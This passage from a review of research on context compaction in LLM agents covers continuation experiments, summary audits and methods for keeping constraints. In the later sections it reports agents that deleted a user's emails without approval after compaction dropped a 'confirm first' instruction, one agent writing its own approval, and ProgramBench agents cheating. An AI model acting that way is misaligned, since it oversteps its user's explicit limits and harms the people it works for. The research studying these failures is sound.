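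Their experiments also show that a memory with enough space can still lose results the agent needs. In another task, the memory had room for all 16 earlier results that the next step might require. A common rule, which discards whatever the agent has gone longest without using, scored only 41.0% because it discarded some of those results and kept older ones. Keeping the right 16 scored 93.4%, and so did the common rule once the experimenters restored what it had discarded.

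### What the theorems do not cover

The equivalence between summaries and messages applies to a single compaction, which Tirmazi and colleagues call the most favourable case for the agent. They leave open how errors grow over repeated compactions in a long task. The theorem does not support assuming that each compaction loses the same share of facts. A fact kept in one compaction because of its importance may be more likely than average to survive the next.

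The theorem also requires that the later question doesn't depend on what the summary contains. It covers questions drawn from a known distribution and questions that an adversary chooses without seeing the summary. But an agent's summary affects what the agent does, and therefore what it needs to know next. If the billing agent's summary omits the tax report, the agent may change the shared library and then have to find out how the tax report rounds its prices. With a fuller summary, it would never face that question. One open problem that Tirmazi and colleagues list is the case where an adversary sees the summary before choosing the question.

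A minimum size holds for every possible compactor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any practical one can reach it. For most real tasks, nobody knows the minimum. Calculating it for the billing job would require listing everything the later stages might need, including what the agent would need after each possible mistake.

Researchers can estimate how much information a run needs from records of what the agent looked at and later used, but these estimates have not predicted failure well. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated this requirement for 3,592 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Runs that needed more information at their peak failed more often, but their tasks also tended to be harder. After adjusting for difficulty and run length, each doubling of the peak requirement raised the odds of failure by only 1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

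## Experiments that replace the history at a fixed point

For most real tasks, nobody can calculate how long a summary must be, but researchers can test whether a given summary is good enough. They stop an agent partway through a task, leave the environment as it is, replace the history with the summary and let the agent continue. Among compaction experiments, this design is the closest to a stage trial that starts from a summary.

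### Branching a run

In the billing job, a researcher might stop the agent at the end of stage two, when it has chosen a fix but not written any code, and run several new continuations from that point. Some get the original record and others get a summary, with everything else kept the same. If the agent finishes the job in 80% of continuations with the record and 60% with the summary, replacing the record lowered the completion rate by 20 percentage points.

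*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that can save its complete state and restore it into several branches. It calls a comparison *paired* only if the branches share an identical past and differ in exactly one controlled change. Agents built on language models choose their actions partly at random, so two continuations from the same text can end differently. Researchers therefore also have to run several continuations from each branch and compare success rates.

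For coding tasks, the environment also has to be restored carefully. Chen and colleagues started from an unmodified repository and repeated every tool call the agent had made before the cut, in the original order. They rejected the result if any command failed to complete, but did not require identical outputs, since details such as timestamps change from run to run. Web research tasks have nothing to restore.

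### Twelve compactors on 200 tasks

CompAct-Bench uses this design to compare compactors. It has 79 web research questions, 96 software repairs and 25 workplace tasks from a private collection. Claude Opus 4.8 was the executor for the web research and software repairs, and GPT-5.5 Codex was the executor for the workplace tasks. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if the executor had solved it in all three screening runs. They chose one successful run of each task as the reference and cut it at 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.

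A compactor then reduced the history before the cut to about 10% of its length in characters. The system prompt and task instruction stayed whole and did not count towards the limit. To stop a model from gaining an advantage by writing more, the researchers' software asked for revisions until the summary was within 3% of the target length, up to 30 calls in all. Of the final summaries, 86.7% were within that range.

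The executor continued from the summary and could take only as many actions as the reference run had left. For example, if the reference run took 20 actions and the cut came after 10, the executor could take 10 more. It succeeded only if it finished within that limit and its result passed the benchmark's usual check.

Averaged over the twelve compactors, 56.7% of continuations succeeded. Continuations from Claude Opus 5's summaries succeeded most often, at 68.5% (95% confidence interval 62.0–74.5%), and those from Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's least often, at 46.0% (40.0–52.5%). These intervals do not overlap, so the choice of compactor matters. The average success rate was about 74% for coding tasks, 43% for search tasks and 32% for workplace tasks.

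Neither executor in the main experiment, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 Codex, was among the twelve compactors, so neither continued from its own summary. The scores therefore don't show how well agents perform when they summarize their own work, as many deployed agents do.

The scores may also be noisier than they seem. Chen and colleagues describe each one as an average over three continuations from the same summary. If those continuations often disagreed, most of the overall scores should correspond to a fractional number of tasks, such as 114⅓ out of 200. But eleven of the twelve correspond to whole numbers, as do those compactors' scores at each cut, so the published figures may reflect a single outcome per summary.

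### Progress in files and progress in text

Replacing the history later in a run made search tasks harder and coding tasks easier. The runs without any history help explain this difference. They started from the same environment states and had the same action limits as the runs with summaries.

| Cut | Search, no history | Search, summary | Coding, no history | Coding, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
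| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

A search agent's progress consists of the candidates it has found, the ones it has ruled out and the clues it still has to check. This exists only in its context, so an agent without the history has more to rediscover in fewer actions when the cut comes later. The summaries added 26 or 27 points at every cut, but the loss they had to make up for was larger at later cuts.

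In coding, more of the progress is saved in the repository. Fewer than a third of the runs had edited a file by the first cut, but 71% had by the second and 88% by the third. Continuations succeeded 86.9% of the time if the run had already edited a file and 53.0% of the time if it had not. Often there was little left to do, and 41% of the successful continuations from the last cut finished within two actions.

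Agents may edit sooner on easier tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the edits caused the higher success rate. The runs without history are better evidence, because agents at the last cut did far better on the same tasks with the edits in place than without them.

The length of the history explains little of the difference in success between cuts. Histories were longer at later cuts in both search and coding, but success rose in coding and fell in search. Within each type of task, length had almost no correlation with success. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the trend, because each task has only one cut, and Chen and colleagues balanced the three groups of tasks by length but not by difficulty. All twelve compactors scored highest on coding at the last cut, but they all summarized the same tasks, so that group may have been easier.

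At the first coding cut, agents with a summary succeeded slightly less often than agents with no history, at 64.0% against 66.7%. With only 33 tasks in that group, the difference is less than one task. That is too small to show that the summaries did harm, but it suggests that they added little on average. The history at that point averaged only 2,300 tokens, and a summary was about a tenth as long. Agents also had most of their actions left, so they could read the code again. Results varied by compactor. Kimi K3's summaries led to three more successes than having no history, while Qwen 3.7 Plus's led to five fewer.

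A coding agent can also have important progress that isn't yet in any file. In a repair of SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent had diagnosed the fault by the cut and found an existing function that could fix it, but had edited nothing. Eight of the twelve summaries named that function, and four of those eight led to a successful repair. None of the four summaries that omitted it did. One agent with such a summary used four of its eight remaining actions to find the function again and ended up changing only one line. The billing agent is in the same position at the end of stage two.

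### Six kinds of error and two ways to fail

To see what had gone wrong, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol list what an agent would need to know at each cut, about 28 items per task. The model then checked every summary against the list without seeing how the continuation had ended. It judged that the summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. It also labelled six kinds of error, and one summary could have several. The last two columns show how common each error was among continuations that failed early and those that ran out of actions.

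| Error | What is wrong with the summary | Failed early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | It lacks an important fact or identifier | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Factual distortion | It contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | It presents an open hypothesis as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | It omits or reopens a question the agent had settled | 0.0% | 3.6% |
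| Progress or state loss | It misreports finished or remaining work | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | It changes or drops a requirement | 25.4% | 24.3% |

Running out of actions accounted for more than 91% of failures in each type of task. An agent that lacks a fact, or doesn't know it has finished a step, may do the work again. Among the failed continuations, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission than when it did not. For progress or state loss, the difference was 13.8 points.

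The other way to fail was to stop early, usually with a wrong answer. This can happen when a summary turns a guess into a fact. One search question asked about a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by the merger of a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. In the reference run, the agent kept looking and eventually found the right school. Some summaries presented Emmanuel College as the answer, and two agents that received them submitted a wrong answer after two actions. Summaries from ten of the twelve compactors led to early failure on this question.

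A summary can also contain the right fact but leave its importance unclear. In another search task, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors when the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the mismatch, so an audit that checked only whether the fact was present would score them the same. Three made clear that the agent had ruled the article out, and one listed the mismatch without suggesting another check. The agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left open whether the article might still be right. The agent used up all 39 remaining actions with five of these, and took at least 22 to succeed with the other three.

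The evidence that particular errors lead to particular failures is weaker than these cases suggest. Chen and colleagues report error rates only for failed continuations, so readers can't tell whether the same errors were less common among successes. The early-failure percentages are consistent with only 67 cases in total, and 21 of those appear to come from two search questions. A difference of about ten points between the two groups could easily be chance. People checked some of the model's labels, but Chen and colleagues don't report the agreement rate.

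### The missing full-history run

CompAct-Bench does not establish that compaction caused the entire drop to 56.7%, even though the executor had solved every task three times out of three. Testing this would require full-history continuations under the same action limit, and neither the main experiment nor the appendix includes them.

The limit alone could cause many failures. An agent doesn't take the same number of actions each time, so a new continuation may need more than the reference run did, even with the full history. If the reference run was typical, up to about half of the new continuations could exceed its length and so count as failures. In the coding runs that started over in the original repository, agents solved only about half of the tasks even with about three quarters of the reference run's actions, which shows how strict the limit can be. The limit can't have mattered as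 much at the last coding cut, where agents with summaries succeeded in 86.1% of cases.

Chen and colleagues argue that the action limit cannot explain the search results by itself. Within each search cut, tasks with more actions remaining did not succeed significantly more often. But a task has more actions remaining only because its reference run was longer, and longer tasks are probably harder, which could offset the benefit of the extra actions.

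Selecting tasks by past success also makes some decline likely. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three screening runs in a row, but it would still fail that task one time in five with its full history and no tight limit. The selection also leaves almost no room for improvement, because it excludes tasks that the agent usually fails but might solve with a good summary.

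Most of the histories were also probably too short for compaction to help. The average coding run was 8,800 tokens, far below the threshold at which a normal harness would compact it, and context rot should be slight at that length. For all these reasons, the benchmark is much better at detecting a loss from compaction than a benefit. It is better suited to comparing compactors, since all twelve were tested on the same tasks with the same limits.

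One of its longest search tasks does suggest a benefit. The agent had taken 145 actions and accumulated about 700,000 characters of history without finding a good candidate. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary identified a search result that the agent had never opened as the probable source of the answer. The next agent confirmed this in three actions, whereas the reference run had needed 49 more. Ten other compactors' summaries also led to the answer, in 9 to 30 actions. Nobody ran a new continuation with the full history, which might have been just as quick.

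### Repeated compaction in AppWorld

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* studies agents in AppWorld, where they can recover much of what they lose because the applications still hold the data. In the main experiments, the model MiniMax-M3 executed the tasks and compacted its own history whenever the text exceeded a token budget. The compaction prompt came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

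On 147 tasks, summaries were no better than deleting the oldest turns at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, and deletion sometimes did slightly better. But at the smallest budget, which was below 4,000 tokens, agents with summaries solved 72.8% of the tasks, compared with 42.2% for agents with only the latest turns.

The researchers explain that deletion leaves the recent actions and results word for word, so the agent can see exactly where it is in the task. It can look up older data again if necessary. A summary covers more of the history but may blur the latest steps. When the budget is very small, the few turns that fit no longer make up for what the agent has lost, and it has to keep retrieving it.

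This result depends on the tasks and the model. On a separate set of 168 tasks with a window of 4,096 tokens, agents with OpenClaw summaries succeeded in 71.4% of runs and agents with deletion in 63.7%. The advantage came from the hard tasks, where summaries led 60.3% to 33.3%, while deletion led 92.1% to 87.7% on the easy tasks. With Kimi K2.7-Code in place of MiniMax-M3, deletion was better overall, at 58.3% against 46.1%.

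Compaction also made agents less consistent. With their full history, MiniMax-M3 agents solved 94.0% of the 168 tasks at least once in two runs and 77.4% in both. With OpenClaw summaries, the figures were 83.3% and 59.5%. The gap between the two figures, which is the share of tasks that agents solved exactly once, rose from 16.6% to 23.8%. This gap also widened as the budget shrank in the earlier set of tasks.

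A moderate drop in reliability can produce this pattern. Suppose compaction lowers an agent's chance of solving a task from 100% to 70%. In two independent attempts, the agent will solve the task at least once 91% of the time, but both times only 49% of the time. A researcher who checks only whether the agent solves the task at least once would miss most of the drop.

### Recognizing recent events and the end of the task

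The researchers then tested how the text affects single decisions. They took the last decision before an agent had ended its run, rebuilt the context in three ways and sampled ten possible next actions from each. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, agents with a summary more often kept working when they should have stopped. They chose to finish in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with their full history and 77.2% for agents with only the latest turns.

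Deleting old text appears to have helped with this one decision. Agents finished less often when given the full history than when given only the latest turns, even though the full history included those turns.

Another test measured how strongly recent events influence an agent after compaction. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each version of the context and compared how often each type of action occurred, using *total variation distance*. This is 0 if two versions produce every type of action equally often and 1 if they have no types of action in common. The researchers corrected it for random variation between samples.

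The distance from the full-history reference was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary followed by the recent events in full, 0.233 when the compactor had merged those events into an updated summary, and 0.289 when the events were missing. Merging the recent events into the summary therefore had only about 40% of the effect of keeping them in full. This shows that compaction changed the agent's choices, but not that every changed choice was worse.

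### Five actions after each compaction

The TRACE study followed agents after 590 real compactions. TRACE is the study's method for improving a compaction prompt. At each compaction, the researchers restored the environment and started some continuations from the text before compaction and others from the text after it. They ran 4,640 continuations, each at most five actions long.

Compaction made the first action 10.8 percentage points more likely to end in an error, and errors remained more common throughout the five actions. Exact repeats of earlier tool calls rose by 3.1 points at the first action and by more at the second. This order suggests that agents first tried to act on something the summary had obscured, then repeated earlier calls to recover it.

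Unlike CompAct-Bench, this experiment has a paired control, but the control text was not always the full history. Judging by the numbers of continuations, about 315 of the 590 compactions were not the first in their run. In those cases, the control text already began with an earlier summary, so the comparison measures only the effect of one more compaction.

Five actions may be enough to catch the first sign of many compaction errors. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon these errors became visible in an agent's behaviour. In web research, all of them appeared within two steps. In software repair, 88% appeared within three steps and 96% within six. These figures exclude errors that never became visible, and the first sign of an error does not show whether the agent will recover.

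Counting errors and repeats also misses less obvious failures. In an example from *Slipstream*, an agent was supposed to remove a function's calls from one file and leave them in another, but the summary changed this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the program, which can happen without any edit failing or repeating an earlier one. The TRACE paper acknowledges that its measure may miss this kind of error.

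Their measure was still useful for improving the prompt. At each of 12 compactions, the researchers generated three summaries and ranked them by how many extra errors and repeats followed. They then gave a model the best and worst summary from each compaction, had it propose five new prompts, and chose the one that worked best in complete runs on another set of tasks. On the 168 test tasks, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% with the full history. Kimi K2.7-Code's success rate was 84.5% with the same prompt and 82.7% with the full history.

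Some of these gains may come from AppWorld-specific advice in the new prompt rather than from better preservation of the history. The advice includes which function finds a user's relatives and how to pass an access token. A compactor can copy it into the summary, so the next agent may receive help that was never in its history.

### Following continuations to the end

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, also compared continuations from just before and just after each compaction, but removed the five-action limit and let the agents run until the task ended. They turned off any further compaction, so the difference in success between the two groups is the effect of that one compaction.

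They also prove how these separate effects add up. Let *J* be the average success rate with compaction and *J*₀ the rate without it. For the *k*th compaction in a run, let *Hₖ* be the success rate from the text just before it minus the rate from the text just after it, with no further compaction in either case. Then

*J* − *J*₀ = −E[*H*₁ + *H*₂ + …],

where E is the average over runs with compaction.

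Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time with no compaction, 78% after one, 70% after two and 70% after three. The losses are 2, 8 and 0 points, which add up to the total loss of 10 because, on average, the chance of success just after one compaction is the same as the chance just before the next. The third compaction does no further harm, but the agent still succeeds less often than it would have with its full history.

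Min and colleagues applied the method to 197 compactions in 82 AppWorld runs, with nine continuations from each text. In the 15 runs that had failed, 43 compactions left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and four raised it. Some of these differences must be chance, since there were only nine continuations on each side. But chance alone should raise the rate about as often as it lowers it, so some of the harm is probably real. Including failed runs gave Min and colleagues more opportunity than Chen and colleagues to find summaries that helped, but they found few in those runs.

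In successful runs, 27 of 130 compactions also lowered the chance of success, but the final results didn't show this because the agent finished the task anyway. Of all 197 compactions, 151 added steps to the remaining work, though only 12 added more than five. Only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

The average effect of compaction can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of any one summary. Most summaries in this sample did little harm, but a few left the agent with little chance of success. If an evaluator starts every trial of a stage from the same summary, the measured success rate may depend heavily on whether that summary is one of the harmful ones.

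## Audits of what summaries omit and distort

Continuation experiments measure how much harm a summary does, but they don't identify which of its faults caused the harm. To investigate that, researchers audit the summary by checking it against the history or by asking a model questions that it must answer from the summary alone. The losses depend heavily on the kind of content. Summaries usually keep the goal of a task. They more often lose exact values and instructions about how to work, and they often contain plans that came from the compactor rather than from the user or any tool.

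### Exact values

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested recall with 2,000 invented drug facts, each a measurement for one compound and one target. With every fact in its context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly. The researchers then had Claude compress the facts 36.7-fold, from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and tested it on 20 randomly chosen facts. It answered 40% correctly, gave no wrong answers, and said it lacked the information for the other 60%.

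With only 20 questions, the true recall rate could be between about 22% and 61%. Even 22% is surprisingly high for a summary with 1.5 characters per fact, because it would leave fewer than seven characters for each remembered fact (a compound, target, type of measurement and value). The invented data may have had patterns that let the summary cover many facts at once, so the measured 40% is a poor guide to other material. Zahn and Chana also compare the summary with their own database, Knowledge Objects, which scored 100%, as expected for an uncompressed database.

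Exact values are at greater risk in long histories because summaries grow much more slowly than their input. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open-weight models summarize texts of different lengths. When the input grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens to 3,015, or from 48% of the input to 3%. Asking for more detail seems to have made a considerable difference for one model, gpt-oss-120B, although the researchers conclude that it makes little. Given 96,000 tokens of question-answering material, the model wrote summaries 0.8% as long as the input when asked for a concise summary and 4.2% as long when asked for a very detailed one.

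The values that do reach a summary usually come from the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 14,444 summary entries listing identifiers such as names, dates and file paths, and found a source for all but 3.4%. The summaries came from OpenClaw's compaction software, which searches the last ten messages for identifiers and adds up to 12 that the model left out. An entry can have a source and still be wrong. In one task, the compactor recorded payments of $531 to a roommate, which did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved.

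### Ten summaries of the same history

The same compactor can produce quite different summaries of the same text. Cim and colleagues generated ten summaries at each input length from the same prompt and history. They measured variation in summary length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. To compare meaning, they converted each summary into an embedding and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

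| Model | Variation in length, 4,000-token input | Variation in length, 96,000-token input | Similarity, 4,000-token input | Similarity, 96,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 42.9% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.8% | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.4% | 171.6% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The 171.6% figure probably means that one or two of the ten summaries were many times longer than the rest. Cim and colleagues infer that the retained information also varies widely, but neither measure is a count of facts. Two summaries can both contain the one fact the agent needs despite differing in length and wording, or they can differ only in a crucial number. Still, large differences in length make it unlikely that all ten contain the same details, so an auditor who reads only one may be misled about what the compactor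 usually keeps.

The proposed remedy is to divide the history into blocks and summarize each one separately, while letting the model see everything before that block. Smaller blocks produced longer summaries overall, and these contained more of the information needed to answer later questions, as rated by a judge model. Part of the benefit comes from the extra length.

### Standing instructions

A user's instruction about how to work may apply for the rest of a job, but an agent can often continue without it. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions in a simulated 88-turn conversation, including a client's veto of Redis, a popular data store, and a choice of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then compacted the conversation three times, with more work in between. The table gives averages over five runs. The remaining decisions survived in part.

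| Compactions | Total compression | Decisions kept | Decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 to 1 | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 to 1 | 46% | 53% |

The second compaction removed about a third of the decisions that had survived the first, and the third removed about a quarter of what was left. When someone asks for a missing value, as in the drug test, a model can answer that it doesn't have it, but nobody asks about a veto that was lost in compaction. Zahn and Chana report that the model kept working with full confidence and broke the rules that compaction had removed.

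Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, study what they call *side constraints*, instructions that limit how a model may carry out a task and still apply in later turns. They wrote 15, such as an instruction never to open files in a confidential folder, and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. As judged by GPT-5.4, an average of 17% of constraints survived compaction. A person who labelled 50 of the results without seeing GPT-5.4's judgments agreed with all 50. The test suite is called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper).

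That average combines very different methods. Keeping the last five turns and deleting individual words each preserved almost nothing. Summaries by three open-weight models kept about 9% of constraints on average, and summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, although its histories were more than twice as long. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the setting. In web research, it kept 98% with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints, and 26% with Anthropic's default prompt. In chat, it kept 28.3% with Anthropic's prompt and 6.7% with OpenClaw's. The chat histories join more than a hundred separate conversations, so a compactor might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer relevant.

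Constraints survived more often in short histories and when they appeared near the end of the history. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Anthropic's prompt preserved more constraints with an added request to keep them, but retention in chat stayed below 40%. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness then attached to the summary. This method preserved between 90% and 95% of constraints.

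### An agent that deleted emails

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment based on a February 2026 incident. According to a post by Summer Yue, which they cite, she told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it rapidly deleted emails from her inbox. Business Insider, which described her as an alignment director at Meta, covered the incident the same day. The agent reportedly began deleting emails after the large inbox triggered compaction.

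In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b was instructed to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. The researchers compacted the history once in each of 20 runs, then continued each run five times with a neutral message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

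The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 continuations from the five summaries that kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 continuations from the 15 that lost it. Losing the instruction therefore probably caused many of the deletions. The effect of compaction as a whole is harder to judge because there were no continuations from the full history for comparison. An agent nearing the end of its list might be more likely to start deleting emails regardless of what its context contains.

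### Rules in benchmarks and real sessions

Stronger models lose instructions too, though some lose far fewer than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program by observing how it behaves. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet use, and an original implementation. The compaction prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

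Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. These differences may exaggerate the apparent effect of repeated compaction, because the GPT models could compact 15 or more times in a run and so probably wrote a larger share of the later summaries. The lost rules don't explain why agents started cheating, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

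The same researchers then examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. One model extracted 269 user constraints from the text before a compaction, and another judged whether each was in the summary. The first judge found 81% of them, and a second judge found 75.5%. The losses were concentrated in instructions about how to work, of which 35.9% were missing, and instructions about what to leave alone, of which 36.8% were missing. Only 6.2% of instructions about which features to build were missing.

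Even those two categories survived far more often than the 17% average in CONPACT. The real sessions involved different models and prompts, and the users' instructions related to the work in the session, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into unrelated histories. The 81% is probably closer to what a user of a good coding agent would experience in one compaction. In the billing job, "leave the shared library alone" belongs to one of the two riskier categories. The agent worked out that rule for itself, so copying the user's messages word for word, as Codex does, would not preserve it.

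### Failed attempts, reasons and doubts

An agent that has ruled out an approach needs to carry forward the decision and the reason for it. There is less evidence on how often summaries preserve these, because the audits don't count failed attempts or expressions of doubt separately.

Many compaction prompts don't ask for reasons. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. Eighteen ask for decisions, but by their classification only nine of these also ask for the rationale.

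Decisions may also disappear quickly. In an audit of OpenClaw's summaries, Min and Chen tracked entries that recorded decisions or open tasks. Of those based on tool results or an earlier summary, 22.6% were still there in the next summary and 10.1% three summaries later. Some of this loss is healthy, since an agent no longer needs to list tasks it has finished. The software also counted heavily reworded entries as gone. The figures therefore overstate the loss, but they still suggest that an agent shouldn't rely on summaries to preserve the reason for a decision through many compactions.

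Salle and colleagues removed the model's private reasoning before the compactor wrote its summary, and measured the effect on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the results of machine learning papers. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same with or without it. The test covered three papers with two runs each. Reasoning contains plans, interim conclusions and accounts of failure, and the experiment doesn't show which of these GPT-5.4 needed.

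Summaries can also omit uncertainty. Some summaries in CompAct-Bench presented an open hypothesis as settled. If the billing agent writes that the double rounding is probably the cause and the compactor leaves out "probably", the next agent has less reason to look for a second fault when the tests fail.

### Plans that read like facts

Min and Chen collected 29 prompts, 21 of which call for decisions or next steps. A compactor following such a prompt has to work out what the agent should do next. The harness then places that conclusion beside facts from tool results, in the same list and style, so the next agent can't tell them apart.

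In one AppWorld task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The compactor wrote a to-do item to send the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't requested. The user's original instruction was still in the context, but the agent followed the to-do item.

To measure how common such entries are, Min and Chen took 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's compaction prompt and divided them into 26,881 entries. A model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, judged whether each entry contained information from a tool result or the previous summary.

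| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The last figure overstates the problem. The user's instruction did not count as a source, because it stays in the context after compaction, but OpenClaw puts that instruction at the top of every list of pending requests. About half of the entries in that section would therefore lack a source by definition. Jev also tends to miss real sources, and Min and Chen describe all these shares as upper bounds.

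Next they used language models as annotators to trace failures to the actions that caused them. They excluded nine failed runs from one task template whose official solution was faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Tool results supported four of these entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22. The runs are not independent, since nine of the 35 came from a single template.

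In a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos, following the entry would have been right for 90.6% of entries without a source and 92.2% of entries with one. The failures alone therefore don't show that entries without a source are especially dangerous. Such entries could be common among failures because agents act on to-dos, and most to-dos have no source. A better test is to remove them and see whether agents' performance improves.

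### Checking entries against tool results

Min and Chen do this with a method called *source-judged compaction*. It works in four steps:

1. The usual compactor writes a summary under fixed headings.
2. Software splits the summary into entries and searches the tool results for passages that match each one.
3. Jev receives the entries, the passages and the previous summary, and estimates the probability that each entry has a source.
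4. The software deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

The shortened summary goes to the agent and later serves as input to the next compaction. The check has to run at every compaction, because compactors keep adding new made-up plans. Each summary contained about four decisions or to-dos without a source, whether it was the first of a run or a later one.

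The researchers tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. They ran each task three times. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summary | After deletion | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
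| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The gains on AppWorld are 15 and 12 more tasks, which is fairly convincing. On OfficeBench they are five and two. The average success rate improved less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and falling by one point in the fourth.

It is less clear why the method works. It deleted most to-dos and pending requests in some settings and shortened the summaries by 14% to 27%. The paper does not compare it with a simple rule that deletes those two sections, which might do as well. The choice of judge also matters. When the model that wrote the summary checked its own entries, agents did better than with ordinary summaries in only one of the four settings.

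Deletion can also remove entries that have a source. In a sample of decisions and to-dos, Jev recognized only 64.2% of such entries, so the method would have removed the rest. In one task, it deleted a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

Recovery was possible only because the instruction was still in the context. If a handoff summary is the only record of what the user wanted, deleting entries that no tool result supports could delete the task. Min and Chen acknowledge that in a conversation with several user messages, those messages would have to count as sources, and they have not tested that case.

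### Missing facts and unused facts

Audits usually weight every item equally, but many omissions don't change what the model does. Wang and colleagues tested this with 126 constraints from real GitHub issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. The researchers then gave a model the compacted text and asked it to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. It chose correctly in 80% to 86% of cases, compared with 93% to 98% when they restated the constraint. The model would often have chosen correctly without the instruction, and the rest of the summary sometimes implied the correct choice.

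Other facts missing from summaries are still in the agent's files, and Salle and colleagues suggest that this is why summaries can lose so much without lowering benchmark scores. A rule about what not to touch usually isn't in those files. An audit that treats the two kinds of omission alike will either overstate the harm of losing recoverable facts or understate the harm of losing such rules.

The opposite problem is a fact that is present but has little effect. When Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the full histories with their 15 constraints intact, it chose the correct action in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the setting. Without the constraints, it did so in 46% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Placing the constraint at the end of a summary raised its accuracy to between 93% and 100%. An audit that checks only retention would not detect this problem, because the full histories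 contain every constraint.

Even a prominent instruction does not always stop an agent. In the inbox experiment, agents deleted emails in 13 continuations that began with a fresh reminder not to act. One agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. Another asked the user for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same turn, and went on to delete eight emails.

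## Complete runs compared under different context policies

An audit can show that a summary lacks a fact, but the agent may never need that fact. To measure compaction's overall effect, researchers run the same tasks from start to finish under different *context policies*, which are rules about what stays in the context and when the harness shortens it. The success rates reflect every compaction in a run and anything the agent did to recover from one.

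If an agent performs better with fresh context than with accumulated context, a summary may give it some of the benefit of a fresh start while keeping what it has learned. If it performs worse with fresh context, it needs the accumulated record, and a summary can at best limit the loss from removing that record.

### The cost of a growing history

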